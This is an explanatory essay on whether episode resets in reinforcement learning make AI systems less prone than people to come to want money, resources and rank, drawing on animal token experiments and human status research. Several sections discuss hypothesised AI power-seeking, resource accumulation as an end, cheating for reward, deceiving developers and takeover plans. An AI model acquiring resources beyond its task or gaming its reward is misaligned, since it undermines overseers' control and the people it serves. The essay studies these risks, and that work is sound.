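# Episode Boundaries and Finite Horizons: How AI Training Differs from Lifelong Human Reinforcement

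## How does human reinforcement differ from AI training?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an AI system by trial and error. The system tries something, a scoring rule assigns a number to the result, and the training software adjusts the system to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The name comes from psychology, where reinforcement means strengthening a behaviour through its consequences. For example, a rat that gets food for pressing a lever presses it more often.

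A person learns over one continuous life, in which savings, possessions and reputation last from year to year. An AI system usually learns from many separate attempts at tasks, which researchers call episodes. When an episode ends, the task restarts, and whatever the system had built up during it is gone.

Many people want money and power for their own sake, and one explanation is that getting them has been rewarded throughout their lives. Some researchers think training could similarly lead advanced AI systems to want money and power, though this prediction is disputed. But a system that loses its gains at the end of every task has been rewarded for hoarding far less often than a person has, so it isn't clear how much of the prediction still holds.

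### A coin-gathering agent

Suppose a program plays a simple game in which it moves around a small town, one square per move. The program is the *agent*, the thing that acts. Some squares have coins on them. At the bakery, the agent can swap a coin for a loaf. Each loaf brings a *reward* of 1, but coins themselves bring none. Each episode lasts twenty moves. The agent then loses any coins it still holds, all the coins return to their original squares, and the next episode begins. This return to the starting position is called the *reset*.

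The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives a probability to each possible move in any situation. In modern systems a neural network computes those probabilities, and training changes the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output. A *trajectory* is one play of the game from start to finish, including every situation, move and reward.

Training pushes the agent towards a higher *return*, which is roughly the sum of the rewards still to come. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes the return from step t as

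Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. Say the agent picks up some coins, buys a loaf three steps later and another two steps after that. With γ = 0.9 the return from the moment of the pick-up is 0.9³ + 0.9⁵, or about 1.32. Without discounting (γ = 1) it is 2. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, the return is zero, and nothing in training favours picking up coins at all.

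Discounting keeps total reward finite even if an interaction never ends, and it favours earlier rewards. Murphy interprets it as assuming a 1−γ chance that the interaction ends at the next step. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore learns as if the interaction will last about 100 steps. This length, 1/(1−γ), is the *effective horizon*. For a machine that acts every tenth of a second with γ = 0.95, it is only two seconds.

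Many methods also learn a *value function*, an estimate of the return to expect from each situation. They often build it by *bootstrapping*, or learning the value of one situation from the estimated value of the next. Suppose the agent's estimate is 1 for standing in the bakery with one coin and 0 for standing one square outside with that coin. When the agent steps inside, the learning rule adds the reward for that step (0) to the discounted value of the new situation (0.9 × 1) and gets 0.9. The old estimate was 0.9 too low, so the rule raises it part of the way, say half, to 0.45. On later plays, some of that value spreads to the square before, and so on down the street. If the one loaf is the only future reward, the estimates settle at 0.9 one square away, 0.81 at two and about 0.73 at three. Holding a coin now has a positive estimated value, even though coins themselves earn no reward.

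No situation follows the last move, so the return after it is zero by definition, and a purse with six unspent coins is worth as much as an empty one.

Finally, in the *weight update*, the training algorithm changes the weights after one or more trajectories so that actions followed by better-than-expected results become more likely. It is hard to determine which actions contributed to a result, a problem researchers call *credit assignment*. If an agent picks up a coin, walks in a circle and then buys a loaf, a crude method will also make walking in the circle more likely, and it will take many more trajectories to separate that action from the useful ones.

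### What a reset erases and what it leaves

A reset does not undo the learning, because the weights carry over from one game to the next. It erases everything in the game itself and usually, as Murphy notes, the agent's internal state, which is its running record of what has happened so far. It is a little as if someone lived the same morning a million times, waking each time with better habits but no money.

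| | A person, from one year to the next | An AI agent, from one episode to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Money, tools, rank | Carry over, less losses | Return to the starting state |
| Memory of particular events | Carries over, imperfectly | Usually gone |
| Changes made by learning | Carry over in the brain | Carry over in the weights |

Human life has small resets, such as when the money in a board game goes back in the box. But a salary carries over, and someone who saves at thirty can still be collecting the benefit, and learning from it, at sixty. Even if a human life were counted as a single very long episode that ends in death, it would still differ greatly from AI training, because people learn during that episode, while they hold what they have accumulated.

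Reinforcement learning has a counterpart to lifelong human reinforcement in tasks with no end, which Murphy calls continual tasks. For these, theorists often use the average reward per step instead of the sum of rewards. Training on one unbroken stream of this kind, or *continuing training*, is not the usual way to train language-model agents, the AI systems that write code, use tools and operate computers. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. The agent gets a task, takes an action such as running a block of code, reads the output, and repeats this cycle until it signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on turns. Automatic tests then check the state of the environment and give a reward of 1 or 0.

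*EPO* (2025) used a similar arrangement to train agents on household chores and school-science experiments, both simulated in text, with a single pass-or-fail reward at the end and γ set to 1. Within the episode, delay doesn't reduce the reward, so a preparation on the second turn can earn full credit for a success on the last, and "short-sighted" isn't quite the right word for such an agent. Only the episode boundary limits which later outcomes count. Discounting alone can't explain this limit, since Murphy points out that developers can do without discounting whenever they know in advance how long the task will run.

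Human learning resembles the toy game more closely than one might expect. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on reinforcement learning describes the same comparison of old and new estimates as a model of learning in the brain. Bursts of dopamine, a chemical messenger, track the size of the error, and experiments suggest that they help to cause the learning. The entry also classes money, along with tokens and points, as a secondary reinforcer, which people come to value through its association with rewards such as food. According to the entry, however, reinforcement is only part of how people learn. They also hold rules in mind, recall single past events and plan ahead using a model of the world, and standard reinforcement-learning algorithms often fail to capture how flexibly they learn. A claim that someone's love of money "comes from reinforcement" therefore simplifies the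 human case.

### Means and ends

An *instrumental goal* is something an agent wants as a means to something else. An *intrinsic goal* is something it wants for its own sake. Writers on AI often call intrinsic goals "terminal". The coins in the game are useful only for buying loaves, so an agent that reasons well should want them instrumentally.

One could test this by closing the bakery for good and making sure the agent can tell. An agent that wanted coins only for bread should lose interest. If it keeps collecting them, it may have come to want coins for their own sake, or it may be acting out of habit. Psychologists distinguish rigid, automatic behaviour from behaviour that responds to its outcome, so a better test would also move the coins and block the old routes. If the agent then found new ways to reach coins it couldn't spend, that would be much stronger evidence that it wants the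 coins themselves.

The value function does not settle whether the interest in coins is purely instrumental. Its estimate for holding a coin rises in both cases, because coins predict loaves in both.

### The inference from people to AI

With that vocabulary in place, the argument from human acquisitiveness runs as follows.

1. Money and power help with most ends, whatever those ends are.
2. Because they help, getting them has brought people one reward after another over their lives.
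3. Many people now want money and power for themselves, beyond any use they have for them.
4. So reinforcement can turn a widely useful means into an end.
5. Resources, access and influence also help with many of the tasks on which developers train AI systems.
6. So a trained AI system may come to want such things for themselves.

Step 1 has long been discussed in writing about AI as *instrumental convergence*. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, trace the idea to Steve Omohundro, who argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would by default have incentives to gain computing power and amass resources. They found the case intuitively compelling but mostly philosophical, and tried to give it a mathematical form. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the use of instrumental convergence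 to argue that AI systems will seek power. Even if step 1 is true, it concerns resources only as means, so an agent that stops gathering them when they are no longer useful still fits Omohundro's claim. The human analogy is meant to supply the further step from finding resources useful to wanting them for their own sake.

Step 4 is weaker than it looks because people, unlike trained AI systems, evolved, and natural selection may have directly given them some appetite for status or possessions. To the extent that it did, the human case is less informative about what reinforcement can do by itself.

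Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a version of this inference in *AI Goals Forecast* (2025), a companion to the scenario *AI 2027*. He considers six hypotheses about the goals of "Agent-3", an imagined AI system able to do the work of a research engineer. The fifth is that the system ends up with goals that only correlated with reward during training. Some of these would be accidental proxies. An agent trained on video games might care about making score counters go up, and a counter added to its office software would then distract it from its work. Others would be convergent goals. Because learning and accumulating resources are often useful, the system might develop curiosity and a drive to accumulate resources, which Kokotajlo explicitly describes as ends rather than means.

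One of his two kinds of evidence is an experiment in which researchers trained a small neural network to find cheese in virtual mazes, always placing the cheese near the top right. When they later put the cheese elsewhere, the network's agent walked past it to the top-right corner. This is decent evidence that training can teach an agent to pursue a stand-in for the rewarded thing. It isn't evidence about accumulation, because a corner can't be accumulated.

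Kokotajlo also draws a comparison with people. He observes that most people care about neither their genetic fitness nor reinforcement as such. They care about reputation, careers, honesty and much else, presumably because success in these things went along with reward or reproduction. In his comparison, learning within a lifetime corresponds to the training of one system, and natural selection corresponds to a company trying out different models and set-ups. This leaves open which of the two processes made people acquisitive.

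Kokotajlo also describes how a means might become an end. In this account, training on long computer tasks first teaches the system to reason that it should gather information and resources because they help it finish the job. Repeating this reasoning every time uses computation and occasionally gets in the way, so training gradually removes it, while the system keeps gathering information and resources.

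Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on the scenario, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, gave probabilities of 50%, 80% and 50%, respectively, that proxies or convergent goals would feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour. This category includes every odd proxy, such as score counters, so these are not the odds of an acquisitive AI. The hypotheses can also be true together, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. Kokotajlo objects that convergent goals are "somewhat specific, compared to all other proxies", since the desire for resources is only one of a great many things that might go along with reward. A partial reply is that most proxies work in only a few environments, whereas resources are useful in many, so varied training should favour a desire for resources over any other single proxy. Whether it favours that desire over all the other proxies combined is unknown.

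In the forecast, Kokotajlo supposes that only a tiny part of Agent-3's training consists of week-long tasks. He supposes that most of it consists of far shorter tasks, such as mathematics puzzles and coding challenges, and that the system can work for weeks because it generalises from them. The three forecasters therefore gave their figures for a system trained mostly on short episodes.

### The objection from episode boundaries

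Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, thinks short training supports the opposite conclusion. In an interview conducted in December 2025 and published in June 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he agreed that developers could quite easily train AI systems to deceive them by accident. But he said developers are not going to run reinforcement learning over year-long trajectories, and guessed "a week or a month at most". Wiblin, the interviewer, mentions only a week in his summary and presents it as current practice, whereas Shah was speaking loosely, with a "maybe", about what developers would do.

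A system that learns from week-long trajectories learns what scores well within a week. The default prediction is that it will get reward where it can, by cheating if that works, so as to have a high score at the end of the week. A plan to take over the world would serve a much longer-range ambition, which the training never rewarded. Shah grants that habits from short tasks might generalise to long ones. He calls this plausible because he knows of no argument that rules it out, but he doesn't think we should expect it.

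The same reasoning applies to money and power. In the coin game, picking up a coin on the nineteenth move uses up a move and buys nothing. Training therefore does not reinforce saving beyond the twentieth move, and mildly discourages it when the agent had something better to do. A person who saves too much for this year may benefit from it next year, whereas the coin agent has no later period in which to use its savings.

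Some forecasters also doubt Shah's alternative. The *AI Goals Forecast* also includes reward-seeking among its hypotheses, to which Kokotajlo gave 50%, Lifland 20% and Larsen 5%. Kokotajlo adds that such a system might care about reward within a single episode or about its total reward over a "lifetime" of many episodes, and only the first fits Shah's alternative.

Shah was also arguing about takeover rather than acquisitiveness in general, and his argument is consistent with an AI system that is greedy for a week at a time. Anyone using it to object to the whole inference from people to AI has to add several premises.

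The objection requires that the human desire for money come mainly from long-term rewards, such as savings that pay out for decades or a promotion that leads to the next one. If people come to love money mainly because spending it brings something pleasant within hours or days, an episode of modest length could produce the same desire, and resets would remove little that mattered.

The argument also requires that gathering resources seldom help within an episode. It does help in the coin game, up to a point, and it might help a lot in a week-long engineering project where the agent can secure extra computing time on the first day. Kokotajlo's account of how means become ends requires only this benefit within an episode, even if the resources disappear at the reset.

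The boundary that matters is the end of what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the *incentivized episode*, the span of consequences that the weight updates respond to. This span can be longer than what developers have labelled an episode. If a few coins carry over after the reset and help earn reward in the next game, training can reinforce saving them.

The agent must also learn a goal that includes the episode boundary. An agent that wants as many loaves as possible before move twenty will play every training game the same way as one that simply wants as many loaves as possible, provided both have learned that coins don't carry over after the reset. Because both earn the same rewards, something else must favour the bounded goal, perhaps that it is easier for the network to learn. Shah considers this premise likely but unproven.

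An objection based on short tasks, wiped memories and weights that stop changing once training ends holds only if those conditions persist as methods change. Its strength therefore depends on developers' reasons for keeping them.

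## How do money and rank become rewarding over a human life?

The objection from episode boundaries depends on the claim that people learn to want money from benefits spread over many years. Animal experiments give some reason to doubt this, because an object with no use of its own can become rewarding after fairly brief training.

### How a token becomes a reward

Secondary reinforcers, such as tokens and money, become rewarding only through experience, unlike food, which a hungry rat finds rewarding without learning. Psychologists therefore also call them *conditioned reinforcers*. *On the origin of the reward function*, a paper on how people and animals acquire incentives, describes the standard experiment. A rat repeatedly sees a visual cue and then gets food, until it salivates at the cue. The experimenter then gives it a lever that produces the cue but no food, and the rat presses the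 lever repeatedly.

Once the cue reliably comes before food, it gains some of the food's value by bootstrapping. Any action that produces the cue then takes the rat from expecting little to expecting food, and this jump in expectation strengthens the action much as food would. An animal can also keep a token or a coin, which lets it work now and eat later.

The rat may be pressing only because the cue makes it expect food, not because it wants the cue for its own sake. Experimenters can check by making the food unappealing, which serves the same purpose as closing the bakery in the coin game. *Cultural Incentive Learning* describes a study in which rats learned that a cue preceded sugar water, and then received the sugar water together with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When John Parkinson and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2005, the rats still learned to press a lever for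 the cue. They learned to press it only after the sugar water had lost its appeal, so the cue was still rewarding and the pressing can't be explained as an old habit.

In 1936 John Wolfe, at the Yale Laboratories of Primate Biology, studied a reward closer to money. According to a popular 1947 account in Natural History's *Pick from the Past*, he trained six young chimpanzees to use a slot machine that gave them a grape for each poker chip. The chimpanzees then lifted a weight to earn chips about as readily as they did to earn grapes. They preferred chips that bought food to chips that bought nothing. When chips of one colour bought food and chips of another bought water, thirsty animals tended to pick the water chips. They would also work for a chip that they had to hold for some time before spending it, but they were less willing to work when they faced a similar wait with no chip to hold.

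The next year John Cowles used chips to teach chimpanzees simple problems, such as which of several places to choose. A correct choice earned a chip, and the animal had to collect a number of chips before it could exchange any for food. The chimpanzees learned almost as well with chips as with food, and better than with chips they couldn't exchange. In their study of barter, Brosnan and de Waal (2005) also take these early experiments to show that chimpanzees respond similarly to a token and to the food they can exchange it for.

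Wolfe's thirsty chimpanzees treated chips as a means to an end, choosing whichever colour bought what they needed. The only hint that chips were more than a means comes from a monkey called Trader in the same 1947 account. He disliked bread and wouldn't eat it, but he still sometimes handed in the green chips that bought it. He also offered worthless yellow chips, usually after eating a lot of his favourite food. The account's joking explanation is that Trader enjoyed a deal for its own sake. But he was only one monkey, and with a full stomach he had little to lose from a pointless trade.

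Timothy Hackenberg reviewed seven decades of research on tokens in *Token Reinforcement* (2009). Tokens strengthen the behaviour that earns them, but they also signal how far off the next exchange is. Animals tend to work slowly when they start collecting a set and faster as the exchange gets nearer, so much of a token's effect seems to depend on how soon the animal can spend it. Hackenberg's laboratory also studied saving in pigeons that could exchange tokens whenever they liked. The pigeons built up more tokens before exchanging them when each exchange required more pecks. This requirement was enough to produce saving within a single experimental session, without any long-term interest.

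### Money as tool and as drug

A chip that buys only grapes should lose its appeal for an animal full of grapes. Money buys food, warmth, entertainment and much else, and the behaviourist B. F. Skinner argued in 1953 that its appeal therefore does not depend on any single need. Its owner will nearly always lack something that money has brought before. Psychologists call money a *generalised* reinforcer for this reason, and the idea would explain why well-fed people go on wanting more of it.

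Lea and Webley (2006), in *Money as tool, money as drug*, consider the evidence for this much thinner than its defenders suggest. Skinner's account needs five assumptions:

1. Objects that go along with rewards become rewarding.
2. One object can take on the value of several different rewards.
3. It then works whatever the animal happens to lack.
4. This makes it unusually powerful.
5. All this happens in many species.

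Lea and Webley think that only the first has good support from animal experiments. In nearly all of these experiments, tokens bought one kind of thing, and they were more or less rewarding depending on how much the animals wanted it. Token schemes also work well with people, for example when hospital patients earn tokens for everyday tasks, but those patients already understood money.

A 2015 experiment by Lavinia Tan and Hackenberg filled part of this gap by letting pigeons earn food tokens, water tokens and general tokens that could be exchanged for either food or water. The birds used the general tokens as substitutes for both specific kinds, which supports the second assumption. But they worked hardest for food tokens, so the experiment provides no evidence that generality makes a token unusually powerful.

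Lea and Webley try to explain why money is such a strong incentive when it is only about 3,000 years old, too recent for people to have evolved an instinct for it. In a 1953 experiment they cite, patients told to hang from a gymnasium bar for as long as they could managed about 45 seconds, and about 75 with strong urging. They averaged 110 seconds when the experimenter offered them a five-dollar bill for beating their own record.

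Lea and Webley sort explanations of why people want money into two families. In *Tool Theory*, people want money only for what it buys. In *Drug Theory*, money also triggers an older motive directly, much as saccharin tastes sweet without providing nutrition. Lea and Webley believe both are partly right, and suggest that the older motives are instincts for trading and for playing with small objects.

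Their evidence for the drug-like part is mixed, as they partly concede. Children overestimate the size of coins. During inflation, people respond to the number on a banknote as well as to what it will buy. Young British adults think cash is an unsuitable present for their mothers, although their mothers could use it more freely than any other present. These findings show that people don't treat money as a neutral tool, but not all of them show that people want it for its own sake. People misled by inflation, for instance, could be making a mistake in arithmetic.

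In a brain-imaging study, the prospect of immediate payment activated brain regions that respond to immediate reward, even though the money came as vouchers for an online bookshop and the books would take days to arrive. If gaining money is itself immediately rewarding, people don't have to wait decades to learn that it is good to have.

Allport (1937) called a motive *functionally autonomous* when it had grown out of an earlier one but no longer depended on it. One example was a former sailor who no longer needs to earn a living at sea but longs to be back there. In Allport's account, the new motive can become stronger than the old one. The concept describes well the shift from means to end that the argument from human acquisitiveness relies on. But it doesn't explain when the shift happens or why some means become ends while most, such as bus tickets, never do, and Lea and Webley call it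 "underspecified".

Their article appeared with more than a dozen replies. *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006) objects that the division into tools and drugs is too loose to be useful, since even food and sex can count as either. Lea and Webley accept that they are only classifying theories, and that a drug theory explains little until someone names the older motive that money imitates. The philosopher Adrian Walsh (2006) says their scheme leaves no room for someone who rationally values money for itself. Russell Belk argues that people learn to want money as part of their culture. Lea and Webley answer that people can't learn this the way they learn manners, because they care much more about money than about manners.

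The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks money is rewarding because it makes an excellent prize. It is hard to get, everyone competes for it, and winning a prize produces an immediate emotion. He therefore sees no need to look for a special instinct. He mentions acquaintances who feel tempted to drive farther for cheap petrol than the savings justify, just to win at finding it.

These theories have different implications for AI. If Tool Theory were the whole truth, people would offer no example of a means becoming an end. If money works by imitating an instinct for trade or play, people do offer an example, but it would apply only to an AI system with a similar older motive for resources to imitate. Conditioned reinforcement and functional autonomy give more support to the inference from humans to AI because they are general claims about learning. However, a long life also matters least in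 these accounts, since a rat can acquire a new reinforcer in a modest number of short sessions.

Lea and Webley note that people who grew up in societies without money quickly start using it when they move to one that has it, so they don't need decades of experience with it first. But nobody seems to have measured how long it takes people to love money once they start using it.

### What wealth and rank pay

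Wealth and rank keep bringing benefits over time. Savings that earn 3% a year above inflation more than double in thirty years, and herds can grow faster. *Inheritance and inequality among nomads of South Siberia* describes livestock as a durable store of value that reproduces, so in good conditions a herder with many animals can accumulate wealth more quickly than a neighbour with few.

The rewards of rank are less visible than those of money. The Tsimane farm, hunt and gather in the Bolivian Amazon. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, an overview of long-running research among them, reports that high-status men get support from allies and deference from competitors. These men also have lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol and fewer respiratory illnesses, though they receive no more food from others than their peers do. Good health may be partly a cause of their status,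 since a healthy man is better placed to win respect.

Saving for old age is a better example of planning, in which money is a means to an end, than of reinforcement. A man who starts a pension at thirty and collects it at sixty has done countless other things in between, and no simple learning rule could identify starting the pension as the cause of the payout. He connects the two because he understands how pensions work.

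People also discount delayed rewards steeply. Ainslie points to many reports that they do so along a hyperbolic curve rather than the exponential one that γ produces. A common form is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the amount, D the delay and k a measure of impatience. Take k = 0.01 per day as an illustration. A payment of $100 is then worth $50 today if it is 100 days away, about $22 if it is a year away and about 90 cents if it is thirty years away. The same person would rather have $60 now than $100 in 100 days. Put both payments off by another 200 days, though, and the present values become $20 and $25, so the preference flips. A constant γ never causes such a reversal, because an equal extra delay shrinks both values by the same factor.

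This curve describes what people choose, whereas γ in AI training describes what the training rewards, so the curve does not directly give a human "effective horizon". But it fits poorly with the view of people as patient accumulators. Lea and Webley similarly argue against the idea that money appeals to a hoarding instinct, noting that most people save less than they intend to. Many seem keener on getting money than on keeping it, and getting it is the behavior that rewards with short delays can reinforce.

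Even if short-term rewards create the desire for money, the absence of resets in a human life may allow that desire to grow without limit. The coin agent's savings become worthless at the end of every game, but a person paid every month almost never experiences this. Money left over on Friday still buys things on Monday, so nothing corrects a general liking for having more of it.

### Boundaries within a human life

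People experience some resets. A pupil's marks start afresh each school year. A manager who leaves a company loses their office and authority there. Even keen board game players usually give up their winnings without complaint when the game ends, which suggests that people can learn that some kinds of wealth count only within a particular setting.

When a currency collapses, a whole country's savings go through something like a reset. Lea and Webley report that people lose interest in the dead currency very quickly, as Tool Theory would predict, although there are many anecdotes of people keeping some of the old notes. High inflation in Latin America and Africa, however, did not stop people from wanting money in general. Once they learned that one currency was worthless, they wanted dollars, which still worked. An AI system that learned only that coins vanish after move twenty might similarly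 stay interested in anything that didn't vanish.

The manager who changes jobs also keeps skills, memories and savings, as well as a reputation if former colleagues talk to new ones. The body and memory are the most nearly continuous, lasting until death with some wear. Reputation lasts as long as the same people, or people who know them, stay around. Property can disappear through theft, bankruptcy or war, and for most of human history people lived by foraging and had little of it to keep. Borgerhoff Mulder, Bowles and colleagues (2009), in *Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies*, observe that foragers' material wealth tends to circulate through wide social networks.

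People therefore began to keep lasting stocks of private property fairly recently, long after they began to have lasting reputations. This makes it much more likely that they evolved to want rank than that they evolved to want money.

### Is the desire for rank innate?

Cameron Anderson, John Hildreth and Laura Howland reviewed the psychological evidence in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (2015) and concluded that it is. They defined status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference from others. People's self-esteem, well-being and health seem to depend on how much status they have. People also watch their status closely, prefer groups in which it would be higher and react strongly when someone threatens it. The researchers found these patterns in both sexes and across cultures, ages and personalities, and argued that the desire for status is more than a by-product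 of the need to belong. *Cultural Incentive Learning* likewise counts social motives among the innate incentives, alongside food and water.

The universality of the desire for respect is weaker evidence for a genetic origin than it may appear. In every culture, children whom others respect get more help, more attention and a larger share of resources. If conditioned reinforcement works at all, every child should learn to value respect, and researchers would find the same desire everywhere even without a gene for it.

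Evidence about reproduction bears on evolution more directly. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies. It compared measures of men's status (size or strength, hunting skill, wealth and political influence) with outcomes such as their number of wives, births and surviving children. The overall correlation was 0.19 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.31), which accounts for about 4% of the variation in these outcomes between men. In male nonhuman primates, the correlation between rank and mating success was 0.80.

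An effect of 4% is small for predicting any one man's family, but a small advantage can matter a lot in natural selection if it lasts for thousands of generations. The link between status and reproductive success also seems to be old. Because many foraging peoples are strongly egalitarian, von Rueden and Jaeggi had wondered whether status improved men's reproductive success mainly after the invention of farming. They found almost the same association among foragers (0.18), small-scale gardeners (0.17) and farmers with ploughs or draught animals (0.18). It was higher among herders (0.29), but they had only 15 results for that group and the difference was not statistically significant.

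The study measured men's status, however, not how much they wanted it. It counts strength as a form of status, and strong men may father more children whether or not they care about rank. The results are consistent with an evolved desire for rank but don't establish one, and they don't cover women.

If the desire for rank is largely innate, step 4 of the argument from people to AI loses one of its two main examples, but a different argument takes its place. Evolution also keeps what succeeds, and it would have produced creatures that want rank for itself because rank helped their ancestors reproduce. The relevant period is then a whole lifetime rather than the gap between a payday and a meal, because selection depends on how many descendants a creature leaves.

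The value of money and rank can even depend on what happens after a person's death, because parents leave things to their children. Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues measured how much they leave in 21 populations, using 43 measures of wealth that included land and livestock but also bodily strength, skills and social ties. Their coefficient β is the share of a family's advantage or disadvantage that, on average, reappears in the next generation, with wealth on a logarithmic scale. If β were 0, children of rich and poor parents would start level on average, while a β close to 1 would mean they kept nearly all of their parents' advantage or disadvantage.

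| Economy | β, all kinds of wealth | β, material wealth only | Gini coefficient (0 = full equality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Small-scale gardeners | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Herders | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Farmers | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

If a herding couple own twice the typical amount of material wealth, their child can expect about 1.6 times the typical amount and their grandchild about 1.4 times. For a forager family with twice the typical wealth of all kinds, the figures are about 1.14 and 1.03, so the advantage almost disappears in two generations. The effects of luck also carry over from one generation to the next. In the researchers' model, long-run inequality equals the variance of each generation's random gains and losses divided by 1 − β². This adds about 80% to the variance at the herders' β of 0.67, but only 4% at the foragers' β of 0.19.

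Being born into a rich family is still a considerable advantage. Among foragers and gardeners, a child from the richest tenth of families was over three times as likely to end up in the richest tenth as a child from the poorest tenth. The ratio was about 11 for farmers and over 20 for herders. Some societies deliberately reduce this advantage. Cattle herders in Madagascar, for example, hold lavish funeral feasts that redistribute the wealth of the elite.

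*A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects* reports correlations of 0.15 to 0.65 between parents' and children's incomes in modern countries. Some scholars think wealth stays in families longer than comparisons of two generations suggest.

People began passing on substantial property when they took up herding and farming, in roughly the last 10,000 years. Before that, a family lost most of its advantage when a forager died. Any appetite for rank that evolved among foragers must therefore have evolved mainly because rank benefited people within their own lifetimes.

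### Learning within a life and across lives

Reinforcement and evolution can also work together. *Using adaptive intrinsic motivation in RL to model learning across development* (Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple computer model of this, an agent with two learners. One learns during a life and starts each new life from scratch. The other learns only across lives and provides what an animal might have from birth.

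The agent faces ten slot-machine levers with different average payouts, and a life consists of 100 pulls. The within-life learner estimates each lever's payout and updates its estimates after every pull. The across-life learner is a neural network that usually receives the agent's past lever choices as input, but not their payouts. Its weights change only after each batch of complete lives, over 500,000 lives in all, to raise the return over a whole life. Each learner assigns a probability to every lever, and the agent chooses a lever according to the average of the two sets of probabilities.

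When every life had new payouts, the across-life learner could not identify the best lever in advance, so it learned to encourage the agent to try many levers early on and settle into a habit later. Agents with this encouragement earned 87.7 per life on average, compared with 72.9 for agents with a standard hand-written rule that favours seldom-tried levers and 59.9 for agents that explored at random half the time. In a harder version, where payouts changed during a life, the learned encouragement did not beat both rules at every rate of change.

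In another version, the first lever gave a reward of about 10 in every life and the others gave about 0. The across-life learner then favoured that lever from the first pull, and the agent earned 999.9 out of roughly 1,000 possible. Sandbrink and colleagues compare this with instincts such as fear. An innate desire for rank would work the same way if rank had been beneficial in nearly every ancestral life. Money would be more like a new lever, which each person has to learn about. The agent can't save anything from one pull to the next, so the model can't show whether either learner would become acquisitive.

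In the model, the across-life learner changes only between lives, much as a language-model agent's weights usually change only between tasks. By this comparison, an episode of AI training corresponds to a whole human life, and a weight update corresponds to natural selection rather than to anything that happens in a person's brain when they are paid.

Evolution also trains with resets, since babies are born without rank or savings and, among foragers, inherit little of either. If evolution still gave people a desire for rank, resets alone can't prevent a training process from producing such desires. For that desire to evolve, rank only had to bring benefits within a lifetime. A forager who wins respect at twenty may benefit from it for forty years, whereas an AI agent that secures extra computing power on the first day of a week-long task has six days to use it. On a ten-minute task, the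 agent may have no reason to acquire any.

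## When is accumulation rewarded in training?

Whether six days is long enough depends on what the computing power costs and how quickly the agent recovers that cost. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, and at the first step it can give up 20 units of reward for a tool that adds 0.5 to its reward at every later step.

Suppose a tool costs 20 and returns 0.5 on every step after the one on which it is bought. In an episode of 30 steps, it works for at most 29 steps and returns 14.5, so buying it loses 5.5. An agent that buys it in each of ten such episodes loses 55. If the same 300 steps form a single life, one purchase at the start returns 149.5, for a gain of 129.5. Training would discourage the purchase in the short episodes and reward it in the long life, although the total number of steps is the same.

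More generally, let the tool cost c and add b per step, in an episode of T steps. Buying it raises the return if

b(γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹) > c

Without discounting, this becomes b(T − 1) > c, or T > 1 + c/b, so the tool increases total reward only in episodes longer than 41 steps. In an endless life with discounting, the condition is bγ/(1 − γ) > c, which rearranges to 1/(1 − γ) > 1 + c/b. The left-hand side is the effective horizon, which must therefore also exceed 41 steps. With γ = 0.95, the effective horizon is only 20 steps, and the tool's discounted benefit can never exceed 9.5, however long the agent lives. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, and the discounted benefit over a 300-step life is about 47.

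Training with resets still rewards accumulation when the benefits come quickly enough. If the price drops to 5, buying the tool yields a net gain of 9.5 in every 30-step episode, even though the reset removes the tool each time. The purchase yields a net gain in any episode longer than 11 steps. If the agent could also buy the tool later in the 30-step episode, it would gain by buying up to step 19 and lose by buying from step 21 onward.

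Even a short episode can reward a lot of saving. Suppose the agent can buy any number of the cheap tools, including fractions of one, and their effects add up. Its best plan for 30 steps is to spend its whole income on tools for the first 19 and collect the reward over the last 11. This earns about 67, compared with 30 for an agent that never buys tools. In a 300-step life, the best plan is to buy tools for the first 289 steps, so the longer life mainly delays the point at which saving stops being worthwhile.

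### Discounting, termination and two kinds of reset

A developer can change four features of training independently: *termination*, the point where the return stops counting rewards; the reset of the environment, which removes any tool the agent has acquired; the reset of the agent's memory; and discounting, which doesn't require an episode to end. Researchers often treat the end of an episode as a single event, however. For example, *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning Near-Blackwell-Optimal Policies for Real-World Applications* (Schneckenreither, 2020) defines terminal states as ones "followed by a reset of the system".

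The table starts with the undiscounted 300-step life and makes one change at a time.

| Change to the 300-step life | What the 20-point tool returns to its buyer |
|---|---|
| None | 149.5 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.99 | About 47 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.95 | About 9.5 |
| Termination every 30 steps, but the tool survives | 14.5 |
| Environment reset every 30 steps, but the return keeps adding up | 14.5 |
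| Memory reset every 30 steps, and the tool works by itself | 149.5 |
| Memory reset every 30 steps, and the agent must remember how to use the tool | 14.5 |

Termination and the environment reset give the same figure for different reasons. After a termination without a reset, the tool remains and still adds 0.5 per step. Those rewards belong to later episodes, so the purchase gets no credit for them unless the training software mixes results from different episodes. After a reset without a termination, the purchase would get credit for later benefits, but there are none because the reset removes the tool.

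A memory reset matters most when the agent has accumulated information. An agent that has found a password or drawn a map may lose all benefit from it after the reset, while a faster processor keeps working even if the agent forgets installing it. If instead the environment resets and the agent keeps its notes, knowledge gathered in one episode can still help in the next, but coins can't.

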